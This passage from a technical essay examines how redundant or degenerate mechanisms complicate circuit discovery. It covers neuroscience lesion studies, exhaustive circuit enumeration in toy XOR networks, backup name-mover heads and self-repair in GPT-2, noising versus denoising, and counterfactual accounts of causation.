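4. Count how often each mechanism appears among the sets kept. The mechanisms above a second gap make up the cognitive system.

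Rupert gives the example of avoiding obstacles with three visual mechanisms and one for controlling movement. These four mechanisms produce 50 probabilities for a single kind of behaviour, and twenty would produce about 3.5 billion. The steps would be impractical at that scale, but Rupert offers them as a definition of integration, not as a procedure to carry out.

Redundant mechanisms can do well on this measure. Suppose A and B alternate, each working half the time with a partner C that always contributes. The probability of A given C is one half, but the probability of C given A is 1. A and B therefore each have at least one high probability with every such partner. Both may qualify, even though neither contributes every time and they never work together.

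De Brigard (2017), in *Cognitive systems and the changing brain*, objects that the mechanisms behind a cognitive process change over time while its function stays the same. As people age, for example, the activity behind some tasks shifts from the back of the cortex towards the front. According to Rupert, De Brigard read the account as identifying the mechanisms a person needs for a given task. If the mechanisms at the back were necessary, the person could not later do the same task using different ones.

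Rupert replies that the account is probabilistic and doesn't require any component to be necessary. One person might use separate subsystems for the same task on different occasions. Rupert adds that the account concerns the whole cognitive system, something like the self, and wasn't meant to identify the subsystem for one task, such as recognising faces.

Part of the objection survives, because a person's history can be a poor guide to how their brain works now. Suppose a mechanism used to work closely with twelve others. Counting only pairs, it has 24 high probabilities, two for each partner. After it falls out of use, the probability that it contributes when a partner does falls towards zero. The probability that a partner contributes when the mechanism does stays high, because it depends only on past occasions when the mechanism was active. The count therefore falls only to 12, even if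 the mechanism can no longer do anything.

To fix this, Rupert proposes also counting the contributions mechanisms would make in other realistic situations. The count for a disabled mechanism then falls to zero, while one that can still work stays in the system. This matters for redundancy because a spare that has never been needed has no record of contributing. But researchers would have to find out what the brain would do in situations that have not occurred, and Rupert only sketches how the revised probabilities would work.

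The account's focus on the whole system also limits its use for studying one capability. Counting across many kinds of behaviour favours general mechanisms, such as those that keep a person's attention on a task. It would disfavour a mechanism that served only arithmetic, even though someone studying arithmetic wants to find that mechanism.

Shared infrastructure, however, scores very high. Oxygen contributes to every intelligent act, so the count alone would make it part of the mind. Rupert excludes it because it contributes to every process in the body and so makes no distinctive contribution to intelligence. That is reasonable, but he excludes it before any counting, so the probabilities themselves do not separate infrastructure from cognition.

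### Degeneracy and brain damage

Neuroscientists call it "degeneracy" when different structures can perform the same function. The term covers both redundancy and multiple realisation. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes degeneracy within one brain, where alternative systems may be active together or lie dormant, from degeneracy across people, where each person has only one system but not everyone has the same one.

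Early brain imaging studies used a method much like subtracting a control task's circuit. Researchers scanned people doing two tasks that differed by one mental process, and attributed the extra activity to that process. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) describes this as a misconception, because adding a process can change how the existing ones work. A later method, cognitive conjunction, is closer to intersecting circuits. Researchers use it to find areas that two or more experimental factors activate without interacting.

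Some researchers hoped to do better by combining scans, to show which areas were sufficient for a task, with evidence from brain damage, to show which were necessary. Price, Mummery and colleagues (1999), in *Delineating necessary and sufficient neural systems with functional imaging studies*, tried this by scanning patients with brain damage to study how people judge whether words are similar in meaning. *Modules and brain mapping* calls the hope misguided because, given degeneracy, some mental processes may have no necessary area.

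Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why neither brain scans nor lesion studies can find the alternative systems on their own. If a healthy person activates two systems that are each sufficient for a task, a scan shows both but doesn't show that one would be enough. A lesion to just one may do no visible harm, like a single ablation in the toy network. They propose alternating between lesion studies and scans of both healthy people and patients.

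Lesion studies can easily miss such a pair. Suppose 10% of patients have damage to one area and, independently, 10% have damage to another. If the task needs both areas, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, of patients will have trouble with it. If either area is enough, only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, will. To tell these cases apart, researchers need patients with damage to each area separately and patients with damage to both. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) also uses degeneracy to explain why combined lesions can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, the pattern that gives a positive γ in the toy network.

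*Modules and brain mapping* reports a possible example of redundancy in reading. Two patients could still read after damage to one of two routes, one through the left parietal cortex and the other through the left putamen and insula. A third patient had damage to both routes and read poorly. Three patients are not much evidence, and the third may simply have lost more tissue. But scans of healthy readers also fit redundancy, because people with more activity in the left putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex.

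People also differ in how they read. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes a scanning study by Kherif and colleagues in which people reading words aloud showed four patterns of brain activity but performed equally well. Everyone activated the motor cortex, which probably controls speech, and an area that probably recognises words, but activity in the frontal cortex varied. Intersecting these readers' activity patterns would keep the input and output stages and lose much of what happens in between.

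People can also use different brain areas for the same arithmetic. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites a study of native Chinese and native English speakers who did simple sums equally well with the same numerals. One group mainly used areas near the brain's language regions, and the other used visual and premotor areas. Scans like these can show that activity differs, but not whether either group could also have used the other's system.

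Chalmers calls lesion studies "methodologically dangerous" because damage changes the brain's organisation, so a system that supports an experience in a healthy brain may not do so in a damaged one. Recovery is also ambiguous, because a patient who reads normally years after a stroke may have had a spare route for reading all along or may have developed one since.

*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies by arguing that their main contribution was to separate the functional parts of cognition, which didn't require locating those parts in particular brain areas. The usual evidence for such a separation is a dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. In *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, Zerilli argues that redundancy explains dissociations better than the traditional idea of separate specialised modules. If two abilities depend on separate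 copies of the same mechanism, damage to one copy could impair only one ability, even though both work in the same way.

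## Small networks in which every circuit can be listed

Neither neuroscientists nor researchers who study large language models can try every combination of parts. If two searches return different circuits, the network may have two mechanisms, or one of the searches may have gone wrong. In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit, so if several pass, the search algorithm can't be the reason.

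### Boolean functions

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues listed every circuit in small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. One of these functions was XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input pairs, so it is easy to check every circuit on all of them. A circuit has zero error if its output is right for every pair.

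As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the study, the researchers tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit and then work out which algorithm it carries out. The other was to propose an algorithm and then look for a part of the network that matches it causally, so that changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect. Neither strategy gave a single answer. The lack of uniqueness took four forms:

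1. Several circuits in one network had zero error.
2. A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
3. Several algorithms matched the same network.
4. A single algorithm matched several subspaces, meaning different sets of directions in the network's activations.

The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

The first form directly affects the intersection method, because a search may return a different circuit for each task. The fourth matters if the researcher's components are directions rather than neurons or heads, because two analyses could find the same variable in different directions and appear to share nothing. Multiple interpretations and multiple algorithms don't change which components two circuits share, but they make it harder to say what the shared components do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*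 (2026) concludes from the study that comparing individual circuits or interpretations is ill-defined, and proposes comparing whole families of circuits that implement the same interpretation.

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study, illustrates the problem of interpretation with an XOR network built by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ and three hidden neurons, whose outputs are very close to 0 or 1:

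h₁ = 1 when x₁ = 1

h₂ = 1 when x₂ = 1

h₃ = 1 when both inputs are 1

The network outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than ½.

On one reading, h₁ − h₃ means "x₁ but not x₂", h₂ − h₃ means "x₂ but not x₁", and the output neuron computes OR. On another, 1 − h₃ means "not both", h₁ + h₂ − h₃ means "at least one", and the output neuron computes AND. Changing the neurons' values can't show which reading is right, because both are ways of writing the same sum. But both use the same three neurons, so a circuit search would return the same components in either case.

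### Why the number of circuits is not enough

The hand-built network also shows that several perfect circuits can share a mechanism. It has six connections from the inputs to the hidden neurons and three from there to the output, which makes 2⁹ = 512 possible circuits. If deleting a connection means setting its weight to zero, four of the 512 compute XOR. All four contain the same seven connections and differ only in whether they include the other two, which already have a weight of zero.

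If the network has five more hidden neurons that have no effect on the output, a circuit can include or omit each of them, so there are 2⁵ = 32 perfect sets of hidden neurons. All 32 sets contain h₁, h₂ and h₃, and their intersection is exactly the mechanism.

Suppose instead that the original network gains a second copy of each of its three neurons, with the same weights. It still computes XOR. A set of neurons now works if it has at least one copy of h₁, at least one of h₂, and enough copies of h₃ to cancel them when both inputs are 1. Of the 64 possible sets, 17 work, and eight of those are minimal, with one copy of each original neuron. The three neurons left out of any minimal set form another minimal set, so no neuron is in all eight.

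So the network with 32 perfect circuits has a common core of three neurons, while the network with 17 has none. To tell whether an intersection is empty, researchers need to know which components are in the minimal circuits, not just how many perfect circuits there are.

The overlap between two circuits can also be misleading. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of alternative circuits in language models, distinguishes ordinary non-uniqueness, which requires only two different faithful circuits, from a strong form in which two faithful circuits barely overlap. The hand-built network meets only the weaker definition. In the doubled network, some pairs of minimal circuits share two of the four neurons they contain between them, an overlap of 0.5, even though no neuron belongs to all eight minimal circuits.

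Single ablations would give the wrong answer here because h₃ is an opposing component. Deleting either copy of h₃ makes the doubled network fail when both inputs are 1, so both copies look indispensable. But each copy is missing from four of the eight minimal circuits.

### Network size, sparsity and task complexity

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference, investigates what makes equivalent circuits more common. The researchers trained small MLPs on Boolean tasks and varied the architecture and training method.

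Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with the earlier study. This could mean that larger networks learn more spare mechanisms, but the number of perfect circuits also doubles with each neuron that does nothing. Counting only minimal circuits would remove this effect.

Methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. These included L1 regularisation, which penalises the total absolute size of the weights during training and so pushes many of them to zero, and orthogonalisation, which pushes weight vectors towards being at right angles. The weak correlation is a little surprising, since a network with fewer working connections should have less room for spare circuits. One possible explanation is that zero weights add to the number of circuits, as in the hand-built network, where two of them turned one circuit into four. Orthogonal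 weights would prevent exact copies of a neuron, but not two different mechanisms for the same function.

Task complexity was a strong predictor, with networks collapsing to a single causal pathway and their circuits becoming increasingly redundant as tasks became simpler. These findings are compatible, since the hand-built network with five useless neurons has one pathway and 32 perfect circuits. If the trained networks are similar, the many circuits in each network would share its single pathway, and intersecting them would preserve it. The intersection method might therefore be safer on simple tasks than the number of circuits suggests.

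### Whether the intact network uses the circuit

A subnetwork can compute a function without being the one the full network uses. Suppose we add two more groups of three neurons, D and D′, to the hand-built XOR network. D is a copy of the original group, and D′ is a copy with the signs of its output weights flipped, so their contributions always cancel. But D computes XOR when everything else is ablated, so a complete list of perfect circuits would include it. D doesn't act as a backup either, because if we deleted the original group, D and D′ would still cancel and the network would output 0 for every input.

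One way to test a circuit without removing the rest of the network is to mix values from two runs. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about another small XOR network, uses a clean run and a run on a different, "corrupted" input to compare several circuits that had survived earlier tests. It scores each circuit on four properties:

- Sufficiency: if the circuit's clean values go into the corrupted run, does the clean answer return?
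- Necessity: if the circuit's corrupted values go into the clean run, does the clean answer disappear?
- Completeness: if everything outside the circuit takes its clean values in the corrupted run, does the clean answer stay away? If it returns, the rest of the network can do the work.
- Independence: if everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted values in the clean run, does the clean answer remain?

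Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. One set of neurons scored highest on both completeness and independence, the two tests that change the rest of the network. This is some evidence that a list of circuits with perfect scores on the first two tests overstates the number of real candidates, although it comes from one network and four inputs.

When the post compared different sets of connections among those same neurons, the leading sets again had the same scores. In some pairs, neither set contained the other. Such sets could still share a common core, since two sets that each add a different useless connection to the same core also fit this description.

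Mixing runs can pick out a group that does nothing in any normal run. D, for example, passes all four tests. D and D′ normally cancel, but if D takes its values from another run while D′ does not, the output changes to the other run's answer. Deleting the original group reveals the mistake.

### Every subset of 14 attention heads

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used a similar swap to make complete tables for trained networks. They ran a network on a base input and on a donor input with a different answer, then copied the values of a chosen set of components from the donor run into the base run. The swap succeeded if the network then gave the donor's answer. They called a set sufficient if its success rate was above a threshold, usually 0.9.

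The first experiment used 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and learned to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set of units had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so perfect accuracy did not determine even the size of the circuit.

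He and colleagues then studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture. Those five shared a training recipe and differed from one another only in their random seed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore more than 10⁴³ sets of heads, too many to test. For each model, they chose the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts, swapping the heads' outputs at the last token. They also tested all 144 heads individually and in every possible pair.

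The table gives the best success rate for sets of up to one, two and three heads. Head 8.10 is head 10 in layer 8, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Smallest set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 8.10, 8.6, 7.9 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 10.10, 8.4 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 10.7, 8.0 |
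| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 10.5, 8.7 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 10.0, 8.6 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 9.0, 8.7 |

Each model had only one sufficient set of the smallest size. In the five seed models, that set was the only sufficient pair out of 10,296. This looks very different from the Boolean networks, which had many perfect circuits.

However, a model with a unique smallest set can also have larger minimal sets. If the seed 21 model also had a minimal set of four heads without head 8.4, the intersection of all its minimal sets would not contain 8.4.

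Swapping also treats redundant copies differently than ablation does. In the doubled XOR network, if we swap in the donor's values for all three neurons in one copy, the output changes correctly from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0, because the other copy is enough to keep it at 1. To pass a threshold of 0.9, we have to swap neurons from both copies. Two redundant heads could therefore appear in the table as one indispensable pair. This would help the intersection method, because each task's circuit would include both copies. But a unique pair is then not evidence against redundancy. The three heads in GPT-2 small's smallest set belong to a group of four that Wang and colleagues had identified as doing similar work in the IOI circuit.

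The results also depend on the threshold. GPT-2 small's set would fail at a threshold of 0.91, and so would the pairs for seeds 49 and 343. At 0.95, those two seed models need three heads, while the other three still need two. He and colleagues followed the seed 21 model through the second half of its training. The best pair's success rate fell from 0.958 to 0.937 and was back up to 0.963 by the end. At the 0.95 threshold, the circuit therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

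The differences between seeds are less informative about redundancy. Heads in the same layer have no natural order, so head 4 in one model doesn't correspond to head 4 in another. All five pairs have one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, so the models may use much the same mechanism in slightly different places. That would be multiple realisation across networks, which wouldn't show whether any single network has a spare circuit.

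Listing every circuit soon becomes impractical in larger models. He and colleagues also studied models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, searching for a sufficient set and then trying to rule out every smaller one. For a model with 336 heads, ruling out all 56,280 pairs took about 113,000 swaps, or roughly two per pair. At the same rate, ruling out all sets of three would take about 12.5 million swaps.

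### How far toy networks can be trusted

Toy tasks may exaggerate redundancy because they are easy for a circuit to pass. An XOR circuit only has to output the correct 0 or 1 on four inputs. A stricter metric can rule out the alternatives, as it did in the toy network with an opposing component. If circuits in the doubled network had to reproduce the sum that reaches the output neuron, only the full set of six neurons would pass. A task with more inputs should also rule out circuits that give the right answers by chance.

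Checking every input gives exact success rates, whereas studies of language models have to estimate them from samples. He and colleagues considered cases in which even the best set of heads of the allowed size fell half a percentage point short of the threshold for sufficiency. A researcher who estimated success rates from 100 prompts would wrongly report a sufficient set 38% of the time, and one who used 2,000 prompts would do so 16% of the time. Some apparent alternative circuits in language models could therefore be sampling errors.

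On the other hand, toy networks may understate redundancy because they have little room for spare circuits. Both Boolean studies found more circuits in larger networks, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits are still not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a language model also has to fit many more abilities into its weights, which could leave less room for spare circuits for each ability. We can't tell from XOR results which effect is larger.

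Listing the circuits for one task also doesn't directly test the intersection method, which compares tasks. A small network with two outputs could test it. Suppose the hand-built network gets a second output for AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1. This output only needs to read h₃. The XOR circuit is {h₁, h₂, h₃}, the AND circuit is {h₃}, and their intersection correctly identifies the shared neuron. In the doubled network, where either copy of h₃ is enough for AND, a search that chose a copy at random separately for each task would leave the intersection empty half the time.

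## What ablation reveals and hides when components can replace each other

Most of the evidence about redundancy in language models comes from removing a few components and measuring how well the model still performs. If performance barely drops, other components may have taken over, but there are also less interesting explanations.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case comes from the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that write the answer straight to the output. For each head, they swapped in its value from the contrasting sentence, but only along the direct path to the logits, so the swap could not affect any other head. Three heads stood out, which they called name movers because they attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output.

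They then knocked out all three at once and let the rest of the model's activations change in response. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the direct-path search in the ablated model, they found that other heads were now producing the answer. They added the eight strongest to the circuit as "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name.

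Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout and measured a larger drop of 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so they were already helping a little before the knockout. To test whether this increase caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This produced a further drop of 0.57. Freezing a different set of eight, chosen by their own method, produced a further drop of 0.90 instead, so the original list probably leaves out some heads that contribute to the recovery.

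Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This pattern gives a positive γ in the toy network.

### Self-repair in other models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

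McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays, by replacing the layer's output with values from other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after an ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

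Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to single attention heads and ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, though sometimes the model did better without the head, and it varied too much between tokens to be summarized as an overall percentage.

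Rushing and Nanda see the incompleteness of repair as partly good news for circuit searches. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Heads near the cut-off are easier to miss. This is a particular problem for the intersection method, because a head has to pass the cut-off on every task, and heavy repair on one task is enough to exclude it.

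### What causes self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would have a similar effect.

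Rushing and Nanda consider another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads can move names, and the first to detect that a name needs moving moves it and signals that this is done. If researchers ablate that head, the signal is missing and a later head moves the name instead. In support, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads began moving names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they had the impression that the model does not compensate at all for the loss of some basic types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token.

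### Repair without a spare mechanism

A small drop after an ablation doesn't always mean that something else can do the work. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so this step scales up everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda show that, for a head in the last layer of some models,

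change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

where r is the old size divided by the new one. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. More than a third of the loss has disappeared although no other component has changed what it does.

On average across many layers, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. Rescaling mattered less in the IOI experiment, where the backups kept about 80% of their increased importance when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed.

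Repair can also occur when ablation removes the output that a later component was counteracting. In a numerical version of an example from Rushing and Nanda, component P adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7, for a total of 0.3. If we ablate P, N no longer subtracts anything and the total is 0. The logit has fallen by only 0.3 although P's direct effect was 1. By the definition above, the network has repaired 70% of the loss, even though it has no spare mechanism and has lost all the support it had for the answer.

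McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% therefore doesn't show that the model had a 70% effective substitute. Their results suggest that the sources of the repair vary with depth. Other attention layers did more of the repair after damage to early layers. At layer 23 of 32, where the size of the repair tracked the size of the damage most closely, almost all of the repair came from MLPs subtracting less.

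In the IOI circuit, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to two opposing heads, which suppress the right name less once the name movers are ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair similarly in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model that contains this circuit. After ten heads that retrieve information from the text were removed, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Components other than the suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of this, and the rest came from weaker suppression and rescaling.

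### Parallel mechanisms and reactions to damage

Two mechanisms can also share the work all the time, so that removing one leaves the other doing what it always did, without reacting to the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the apparent reaction called "self-repair" is a fixed relationship that also operates in the intact model.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by a dose λ. The normal signal is λ = 1. At λ = 0 the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 they give the opposite signal. For a later component, they then fitted

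contribution to the answer = own + γλ

Here γ is a slope, unrelated to the pair score in the toy network. If a component switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Most components instead followed roughly straight lines, which also predicted their contributions at doses not used to fit the lines. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the component's contribution rose as the signal weakened. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes.

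This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. Gong and colleagues also found that the IOI backups contributed more as they removed more of the name movers. But a negative slope doesn't rule out a spare mechanism. With own = 0 and γ = −0.7, a component contributes −0.7 normally and nothing once the signal is gone, so it only ever opposes the answer. With own = 1 and γ = −1, it contributes nothing normally and 1 once the signal is gone. The second component responds just as gradually, but it computes the answer another way and can replace the removed mechanism.

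The experiments cover only IOI and one other kind of question. The components were also chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold for the rest of the model.

### Noising and denoising

The experiments so far have damaged a working model. One way to do this, called noising, is to run the model on a clean input and replace some of its values with those from a corrupted input. Denoising is the reverse, where researchers run the model on the corrupted input and restore some of the clean values. The two tests can give opposite results for the same components.

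Suppose a component needs both A and B to work. Corrupting either one in the clean run makes the output fail, so noising finds both. If we restore only one in the corrupted run, the other is still missing and the output doesn't recover, so denoising finds neither.

Now suppose either A or B is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting just one in the clean run doesn't change the answer, as in the toy network, so this time noising finds neither. Restoring just one in the corrupted run brings back the answer, so denoising finds both.

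The tests give different results again for a dormant backup. Suppose P normally produces the answer and keeps Q off, but if P fails, Q produces the answer from the same input. In the clean run, only P is on. In the corrupted run, both are off because the input lacks the information they need. Restoring P to its clean value brings back the answer, but restoring Q does nothing because Q was also off in the clean run.

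| Arrangement | Corrupt one part of the clean run | Restore one part in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | Output fails | Output still fails |
| Either A or B enough | Output still correct | Output becomes correct |
| A and B add up | Output weakens | Output partly recovers |
| P with dormant backup Q | Output still correct | Correct if we restore P, not if we restore Q |

Denoising one part at a time can therefore find parallel mechanisms but not a completely dormant backup. Relatedly, Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. No score based only on those measurements can distinguish the two.

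One way to find the IOI backups is to measure how much each head's ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. This measure ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best-performing score from the intact model.

A search over edges can find P even when Q could replace it. If we cut only the edge from P to the output, Q still receives P's signal and stays off, so the output fails and the search keeps P. This explains why the name movers looked important in Wang and colleagues' direct-path test but almost dispensable when knocked out. It may also help the intersection method, because a search that never activates Q will choose P on every task where P is the active component. The method would still fail if Q were the active component on some of the tasks.

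### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising to sort a circuit's edges into three types, according to how a component's inputs work together. They run a circuit search once with each test and compare the results:

- AND: edges that only noising finds, because the component needs all of these inputs.
- OR: edges that only denoising finds, because any one of these inputs is enough.
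- ADDER: edges that both tests find, because each input contributes separately.

Running both noising and denoising at most doubles the computation. This was first tried on a one-layer transformer with two heads, built so that the correct circuit was known. Together, the two tests recovered all of its AND, OR and ADDER gates. With noising, ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP (a gradient method like EAP-IG) all found both edges of the AND and ADDER gates but missed at least one edge of the OR gate. With denoising, all three found both OR edges but missed at least one edge of the AND gate.

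Nobody knows the true gates in GPT-2 small, so Chen and colleagues had to check their labels indirectly. In one set of IOI measurements, they compared the effect of a receiving component with both edges in place, with one removed and with both removed. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two sets of output probabilities.

| Gate | Both edges | One edge removed | Both removed |
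|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

This fits the definitions almost perfectly, but the test is partly circular because an edge gets the OR label only if noising missed it, so removing it alone was always likely to do little. Removing both OR edges eliminated the effect, which is more informative.

They also deleted whole circuits of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small and measured the model's remaining accuracy on IOI. Lower accuracy suggests that the deleted circuit included more of the components that can replace each other.

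| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement comes from denoising, but circuits found by denoising alone reproduced the model's behaviour less well because they lack parts of the AND gates. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from noising, or more faithful with EAP.

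The OR gates in the IOI circuit almost always joined heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads, which help detect the repeated name in this task, feed the same later head through an OR gate. AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. This suggests that OR gates connect backup paths, although the comparison covers only one task and one search method.

In this analysis, all three name movers, the best-known example of replaceable heads, feed the output through an ADDER gate rather than an OR gate. That makes sense if the search cuts edges one at a time, because each cut removes one contribution without activating the backup heads. An analysis of gates can therefore miss redundancy that appears only when a whole head is removed.

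The number of OR gates is also a poor measure of how common redundancy is. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of edges of each type, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges in the same model. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the noising circuit left out, and these will look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges. They acknowledge that their three types leave out some arrangements, such as XOR.

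### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long studied a version of this problem, called overdetermination. On the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. If either stone had been missing, the window would still have broken, so by this test neither stone caused it to break.

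In a case of preemption, one stone breaks the window and a second, arriving a moment later, flies through the empty frame. The first stone clearly caused the break, but it also fails the test, because the second would have broken the window without the first.

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers assume the counterfactual theory of causation when they ablate a component and check whether the output changes. Ablation can therefore miss the same causes the theory misses, in cases of overdetermination, such as an OR gate, and preemption, such as a component with a dormant backup.

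Mueller also warns that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. The output can depend on N, and N on P, without the output depending on P. Suppose P adds 1 to a logit, and N reads P's output and subtracts the same amount. Changing P changes N, and changing N alone changes the logit, but changing P leaves the logit the same because N cancels the change. A researcher who traces a chain of dependent components back from the output therefore can't assume that the output depends on the component at the start of the chain.

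McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of "actual causality", developed by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others. One version of Halpern's definition lets us hold some other parts of the system at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. If we hold Q off, as it actually was, and remove P, the output fails, so P counts as a cause. This doesn't help with A or B individually in an OR gate, because both were actually on. The definition instead treats A and B together as the cause, and each as part of it.

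Gong and colleagues applied the same idea when they froze the backups. Freezing them shows what P contributed in the intact model, but by design it hides that Q could have replaced P.

### Whether a dormant backup belongs in the circuit

If a circuit is meant to explain how the intact model produced an answer, a completely dormant backup does not belong in it, because it contributed nothing to that answer. Rushing and Nanda also caution that ablation can put a model into states that no real input would produce, so some apparent backups may be side effects of the experiment. Including every component that might matter after some kind of damage could also expand the circuit to most of the network.

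The argument for including the backup is that people often use a circuit to predict how changing the model will affect it. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires including it, because a circuit without backups fails when the name movers are removed, while the full model does not. Chen and colleagues tried to make a model unlearn harmful responses. The model scored 93% on a set of such responses before any deletion. Deleting the circuits from two standard searches reduced this to 29% and 31%, while deleting the circuit from their combined search reduced it to 13%. The alternatives in this example may not have been dormant, but a dormant backup would cause the same problem for someone trying to remove an ability.

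The argument for including backup heads in a circuit is stronger when we are looking for a general capability than when we are studying a single task. Rushing and Nanda observed that the IOI backup heads also move names in other text, even when nothing is ablated. So a head that is a backup on one task may be a main component on another. If we leave it out of the first task's circuit because it was dormant there, the intersection of the two circuits may miss a mechanism that could serve both tasks.

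Including backups requires choosing which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar amounts of damage, the known backups no longer ranked highly, and on average they ranked slightly below the other heads. The backups therefore compensate for the loss of the name movers in particular, so a researcher has to know which mechanism to remove before looking for its replacement.

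## Searches for alternative circuits in language models

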